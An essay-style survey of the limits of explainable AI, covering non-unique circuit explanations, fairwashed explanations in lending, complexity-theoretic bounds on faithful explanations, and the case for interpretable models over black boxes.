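A common strategy is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then work out what each of its units does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logical step that fitted its activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

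The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for units that could carry out its steps. Researchers test each match by intervention. They change the value of a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues considered only two candidate algorithms, yet they found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

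Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent did under the second. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem.

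These totals somewhat exaggerate the confusion, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in which units carry it out. A small network has few essentially different ways to compute XOR, so many of the 45,500 are probably versions of the same few algorithms. But the most important result is that the second strategy confirmed two different algorithms in the same network.

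The results from these toy networks may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues did test one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in much bigger systems but think that somebody would have to show why. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, because doing so didn't leave just one in their experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra unit.

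One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. An engineer who wants to stop a network from making a mistake can use any circuit that lets her do so. The reply is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a lender's network "really" combines postcode and occupation into a stand-in for foreign birth. If one valid account of the network includes that step and another doesn't, the lender will prefer the account without it.

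### When the explainer has something to gain

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones, where a person may want to contest a decision. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, so having several helps them. A bank that has refused a loan would like an explanation that the customer can't use against it. If there are many defensible explanations, the bank can pick one that suits it without lying.

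Mattioli and colleagues also warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair model look fair. The examiner's case shows how easily this could happen. Among the applicants with sufficient income and a debt, 80 per cent of the native-born but only 30 per cent of the foreign-born had long residence. Suppose the lender refused a foreign-born applicant from this group because of short residence. Residence gets −0.8 if the reference cases are the group's native-born applicants, but only −0.3 if they are its foreign-born applicants. Both figures are correct, but the second makes residence look less than half as important because most of the people in the comparison also had short residence.

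In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and model. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. A recipient would also struggle to recognise a worthless explanation. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy looked much like those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

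The lender's model has a definite output for every possible applicant, so any claim about those outputs is true or false. But there is no uniquely correct way to condense all of them into a few numbers or a sentence. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision, which goes too far if it means that there is no fact of the matter. An applicant can still challenge a false explanation, but she can't object that a true one isn't the right one unless somebody has specified what the explanation has to contain.

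### Fixing the question in advance

A regulator could fix the question, the contrast and the reference input before anyone applies for a loan, so that the lender can't choose them afterwards.

This works very well for the small loan rule. If the reference has to be an approved applicant, only three of the seven sets of Shapley values remain. If it has to be someone for whom all three facts hold, only one remains. A lender that must list every change to a single fact that would have reversed the decision can give only one explanation, which names both debt and residence.

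Larger models leave more room for sound explanations to differ. Someone who uses LIME has to decide how many altered versions of the input to create and how far they may differ from the original. A counterfactual method needs a measure of distance, which determines whether €1,000 less debt is a bigger change than another year at the same address. Regulators could prescribe these settings too, though they might struggle to justify one choice over another.

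It is harder to stop the lender from choosing its model with the explanations in mind. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared two kinds of model that gave the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, and found that the SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when the predictions agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another, although both had made the same decision about the person. On the breast cancer data, one model allowed many ways to reverse a prediction by changing a single feature, while another with a similar error rate allowed none. A lender with a model like the second could truthfully answer the fixed question with an empty list.

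*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, gives a general proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are closely correlated. Roughly, if income and rent carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on income and another mostly on rent. If the lender retrains and replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them.

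These differences aren't all of the same kind, however. If the lender replaces its model and an applicant's counterfactual stops working, the old letter is still true of the old model, but the lender has since changed its grounds for refusing people. This is a reason to examine how lenders choose models, but it doesn't make the explanations arbitrary.

A subtler trick is to change the model without changing any actual decision. Bordt and colleagues point out that many methods test a model on unrealistic combinations of features, and that its owner can alter its outputs for these. In the loan example, suppose that no applicant so far has had both a debt and long residence, and that the lender quietly changes its rule to refuse such people. Every past decision stays the same. But the refused applicant's Shapley values change from −½ each for debt and residence to −1 for debt and 0 for residence,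 even with the reference input fixed as someone for whom all three facts hold. She might discover the change if she stayed at her address long enough and applied again. In a larger model, the altered cases could be ones that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

An examiner would do better to test the lender's decisions directly, using cases she chooses herself, than to check its explanations. She needs to be able to submit test cases to the model even to find out whether the explanations match it, and Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she may as well ignore the explanations. She could, for example, submit pairs of applications that differ only in residence, or use her own dataset to compare refusal rates between groups.

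This is good advice for examiners, but the refused applicant usually can't submit test cases and receives only one letter. If her decision has more than 100 counterfactual explanations, no letter can usefully list them all, so somebody has to choose which to include. Watson's treatment of Bert and Ernie suggests that the applicant could choose. She could state in her application, or after the refusal, which of her circumstances she can change and by how much. The lender would then have to report every change within those limits that would get her the loan.

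## How short an explanation of a complex model can be

A lender that lists every change that would get an applicant a loan may have to write a very long letter. Better methods may remove some of the obstacles to a short and accurate explanation. The researchers at Anthropic who draw circuit graphs, for instance, gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and a later method may do better. A *principled limit* follows from logic or mathematics, so no method can remove it. (Humphreys's essential opacity is a different notion, because it depends on the nature of the person who is trying to know the process.)

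### Counting the possible rules

Three yes/no facts about loan applicants divide them into eight kinds. A lender can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Any code that gives each rule its own string of bits must use eight bits or more for at least one rule, because only 255 strings are shorter than eight bits, even counting the empty one.

With n yes/no facts, there are 2ⁿ kinds of applicant and 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, and some rules can't be described in fewer than the 2ⁿ bits it takes to list every decision. For twenty facts, that is 1,048,576 bits, or about 27,000 words of English text. For thirty, it is more than a billion bits. Fewer than one rule in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the full list.

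This doesn't settle how long explanations of real models must be, because most of these rules look as if someone had tossed a coin for each kind of applicant, and no lender would want such a rule. The lender's own rule, I ∧ (D ∨ R), stays the same length if the application form asks for seventeen more facts that the rule ignores. A rule that adds up points needs only one number per fact and a threshold.

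Trained networks also belong to the structured minority. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each fits into 16,000 bits, plus a description of its architecture. If it has thirty yes/no inputs, its file is tens of thousands of times shorter than the list of its decisions. The file is therefore already a short description by the standard of the counting argument, though it may be far too long for people. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone who read English day and night at a normal speed would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. At that rate, reading it would take fourteen years.

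### The shortest program

Whether that model has a shorter description depends on its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them.

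No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Finding a short program for a string shows that its complexity is low, but failing to find one, even after years of searching, doesn't show that it is high.

### Four conditions that conflict

In a preprint of May 2026, Suzuki and Wang use this measure to prove that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all occur together. They make the four conditions precise as follows:

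- The environment is complex if C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that turns the input x into the correct output y, is large on average.
- The model performs well if it gives correct outputs a high probability Q(y | x), so that −log₂ Q(y | x) is small on average. A probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits and a probability of 1/1,024 as 10.
- An explanation e of the model's behaviour on x is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as exactly as anyone likes.
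- An explanation is interpretable only if it is short. They don't claim that every short explanation is interpretable, only that a very long one never is.

If L is the largest number of bits that any character of the explanation takes up and |e| is the number of characters, then

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

The constant c doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output, and it may be negative. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs and outputs.

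The proof uses the explanation to help reproduce the output y. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability the model assigns to each output. They can then give shorter codes to more probable outputs, so that the code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. The logarithm in the middle accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins. If the shortest program takes 1,000 bits and the model gives the correct output a probability of 1/1,024, the explanation needs roughly 990 bits, less the logarithm and the constant.

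### How long an explanation the bound requires

The shortest program for an output can't be much longer than the output, because a program can always just print it. The inequality can therefore show very little about a single input. A loan decision, for example, is one bit, which is much smaller than the inequality's constant, so the inequality places no limit on how short an explanation of the decision can be.

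A 500-word chatbot answer takes up about 20,000 bits at seven bits per character, so the inequality can require an explanation about as long as the answer, which most people could read in two minutes. The true requirement is lower because English is full of patterns and even a good model doesn't give any one answer of that length a probability near 1. A complete account of how likely the model is to give every other possible answer may well be enormous, but this theorem doesn't show that it has to be.

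Suzuki and Wang anticipate the worry that the performance term might account for the whole bound, which would then require nothing of the explanation. They answer with an artificial case, a source that always produces the same long, patternless string. A perfect model of it gives that string a probability of 1, so the performance term is zero, and a faithful explanation has to contain the whole string in some form. This proves that the bound can require a long explanation, but the case is very unlike conversation.

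The theorem is more informative when many answers are treated as a single long output. Suppose a model has memorised 100,000 customers' phone numbers, each made up of ten random digits. One number takes about 33 bits, so the inequality allows an explanation of one answer to be very short. But the numbers together take more than 3 million bits, and a completely faithful explanation of the whole model has to include them all. Similarly, an explanation of everything a language model does would have to include every fact the model can reliably state, unless those facts follow from a shorter set.

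The phone numbers also make me doubt that long explanations are always uninterpretable. "The model looks up the customer in this list", with the list attached, is very long but easy to understand, because nobody has to read the whole list. Suzuki and Wang consider long explanations that follow a pattern, such as "01" a million times, and correctly reply that these have short equivalents. That reply doesn't cover the list of phone numbers, which has no pattern. Length is a serious obstacle when a reader needs all the parts at once, as with the weights of a network, but a much smaller one when she can look up the part she needs.

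Applying this to real systems requires a further assumption. Suzuki and Wang don't calculate the complexity of any actual task, and they say there is little hope of doing so. They point out that programs wrote text badly until large language models arrived, and they hypothesize that no short program can write it well. The hypothesis is plausible, but decades without finding a short program are weak evidence that none exists. Their practical advice, to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, is sensible even if the hypothesis is false.

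### When the explanation may be wrong sometimes

Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations for future work, but Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, allows for error. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, much like a surrogate, and asks how the length of the shortest program that computes this function relates to its errors in imitating the model.

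The basic theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, because if the two never differed, the explanation's program would be a shorter program for the model. But the theorem guarantees only one difference, and a surrogate that is wrong about one of the 1,048,576 kinds of applicant still agrees with the lender on more than 99.9999 per cent of them.

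Tolerating errors helps much less when a rule is random and so has no structure. Rao's proof shows that, for almost every random yes/no rule, any explanation shorter than about 18 per cent of the full list of decisions must be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. With twenty facts, an explanation of less than about 189,000 bits would get at least a quarter of the applicants wrong. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, but this is false. An explanation could copy 60 per cent of the list and guess the rest, and it would be wrong about only some 20 per cent of the inputs.

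Structure in the data can greatly shorten an explanation, even if the model has many inputs. Suppose a lender's score changes smoothly with income, rent and spending, and an analyst describes it by dividing each of these into ten bands and giving one score for each combination of bands. This takes 1,000 scores if the three vary independently, but if rent and spending closely follow income, about ten scores cover nearly all applicants. Rao proves more generally that, for smooth functions, the length of a sufficiently accurate explanation depends on how many dimensions the data really vary in, which may be 10 even if the model has 1,000 inputs.

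Rao also concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. The proof measures error by the worst case, so for yes/no decisions, a surrogate that is wrong about one applicant in a million has the same error as one that is wrong about everybody. The result therefore rules out a legal duty to give a short explanation that is right about every possible input to a very complex model. The EU Court of Justice asked for much less in the Austrian credit case, where the agency had to explain how it had treated one woman's data.

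### Short explanations that are hard to find

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. The refused applicant's debt and short residence form a sufficient reason, because the lender refuses everyone who has both. Neither fact alone guarantees refusal.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for different kinds of model. It is easy for a linear model, such as the small network that approves when 3I + 2D + 2R is greater than 4. If nothing about the applicant were fixed, the total could reach 7. Fixing her debt lowers this maximum to 5, and fixing her short residence as well lowers it to 3, which guarantees a refusal. A program only has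 to keep fixing whichever fact lowers the maximum most until refusal is guaranteed.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is *NP-complete* for decision trees. A program can quickly check whether a proposed set of facts is a sufficient reason, but nobody knows a method that finds the smallest one quickly for every tree, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With 100 facts, there are about 10³⁰ sets to choose from. The problem is even harder for neural networks, where just checking a proposed set can mean searching through all the ways of filling in the other facts.

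The result for trees is surprising because researchers usually treat them as a standard example of an interpretable model. Whether linear models are easier to explain than trees depends on the question. If some facts about a loan applicant are missing, for example, someone might ask how many of the possible ways to fill them in would get her the loan. A program can count these quickly for a tree, but the count is very hard to compute for a linear model.

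In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, the parts of a network that can do a task alone. They found that many versions of this problem, such as finding the smallest circuit, are intractable, and that many stay intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

They also found more modest goals that a program can reach quickly. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one indispensable unit. If a researcher removes a network's units one at a time until its output changes, the last circuit before the change still works, and the unit removed next is indispensable to it. She doesn't have to try every step, because she can test the halfway point and then keep halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million units. The circuit she finds may still contain many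 units that do nothing useful.

These hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no tool can always find the smallest reason or circuit quickly. But the networks people train may not be among the hard cases. Engineers who check chip designs regularly solve NP-complete problems with huge numbers of variables, because those problems have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too, but someone has to show this by finding explanations for them.

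People can also often do without the *smallest* explanation. For a decision tree with 100 facts, a program can start with all of them and drop each in turn if the rest are still sufficient. After 100 quick checks, it has a sufficient reason from which no fact can be dropped, though a shorter one may exist. If a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both enough income and no debt, and an applicant has all three, the program might drop the guarantor first and give the applicant the other two facts, only one more than necessary.

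### Whether accuracy requires complexity

Rudin argues that surrogates can't be completely faithful, so she recommends using interpretable models instead. She and her colleagues say that for many problems this doesn't mean giving up accuracy.

COMPAS takes up to 137 facts about a defendant. Elaine Angelino, Rudin and others developed a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. On records from Florida, it found a list that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. This list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Finding the best list is very hard in the worst case, but the program found it for these data and proved that no other list scored better.

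Another example is a 2018 competition, held by the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities, in which teams had to train a black box on home-loan data and then explain it. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, report that deep networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than 1 per cent, which could be due to chance. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model that matched the best black box.

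Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the pneumonia records behind the strange rule about asthma. They used a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each contribution separately. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow. The new model also learned the misleading asthma pattern, but doctors could see and remove it.

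Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) explain why a simple model can be about as accurate as a complex one in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. For many datasets, a great many models are almost equally accurate. The larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Noise is one reason the set can be large. If 12 per cent of people with identical records default on a loan, a more complicated model can't predict which ones will.

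A result in Suzuki and Wang's preprint supports Rudin here, though they use it for another purpose. They show that the true pattern in some data can be arbitrarily complex while a model with a short, completely faithful explanation performs almost as well as possible, so a complex world doesn't by itself require a complex model. They start with a simple pattern and move a tiny amount of probability between two outcomes, one of which takes a very long description to identify. An exact description of the new pattern has to identify that outcome, but a model that leaves it out performs almost as well as one that includes it.

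The evidence comes mostly from tables in which each column already means something, such as age or debt. Even among tables there are exceptions, such as the simulated particle collisions that Baldi and colleagues studied. The deep networks in that study had to find useful combinations of raw measurements, which people have usually already done when they design a loan form.

A single pixel means almost nothing, so an image classifier has to combine many pixels into useful features. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a deep network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for about 15 per cent of pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry, which used features designed by people. Rudin's group has tried to make such networks interpretable while keeping their accuracy. Its ProtoPNet identifies 200 species of bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training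 photographs, and its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary networks. A user can see that the network matched a wing in her photograph to one in a training photograph. But the network still uses many opaque layers to judge similarity, so she may not know whether it responded to the colour or the shape.

Leonelli claims that a decision tree can't replace a large language model. He doesn't compare their accuracy, but nobody has built a small interpretable model that comes close to a large language model at open-ended writing. Many institutions, however, use language models for narrower jobs. In Leonelli's own proposal for benefit claims, the part that is hard to explain briefly is the language model's reading of the claimant's letter, and a clerk can check that reading against the letter.

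### What short explanations can still guarantee

A partial explanation can be short and exactly true even if the full rule is very long. Suppose a lender's rule uses twenty yes/no facts and has no description shorter than a million bits. A refused applicant might want to know whether changing any one or two of her facts would change the decision. There are 20 single changes and 190 pairs, so a complete answer takes 210 bits. The lender can find them by running the model 210 times, without understanding how it works, and can leave out the changes she can't make.

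An examiner can also test how far to rely on a surrogate. If it matches the model's output for 3,000 applicants picked at random, she can be 95 per cent confident that it differs from the model for no more than one applicant in a thousand. This guarantee holds only for the population she sampled, and the remaining errors may all fall on one small group. If she is worried about people born abroad, she needs a separate sample of them. Rao suggests that legal requirements should take this form, with a stated purpose that determines which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what kind of explanation is acceptable.

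Some short statements are true of every possible applicant. A lender could promise that correcting any unfavourable fact, for example by clearing a debt, will never turn an approval into a refusal. This promise takes one sentence, but some of the rules on twenty facts that satisfy it need at least 184,756 bits to state in full. Checking whether a finished model satisfies it could require a search through every kind of applicant. Building it in from the start is easier. One way is to use a network in which every input is a favourable fact, no weight is negative, and no unit's output falls when its total input rises.
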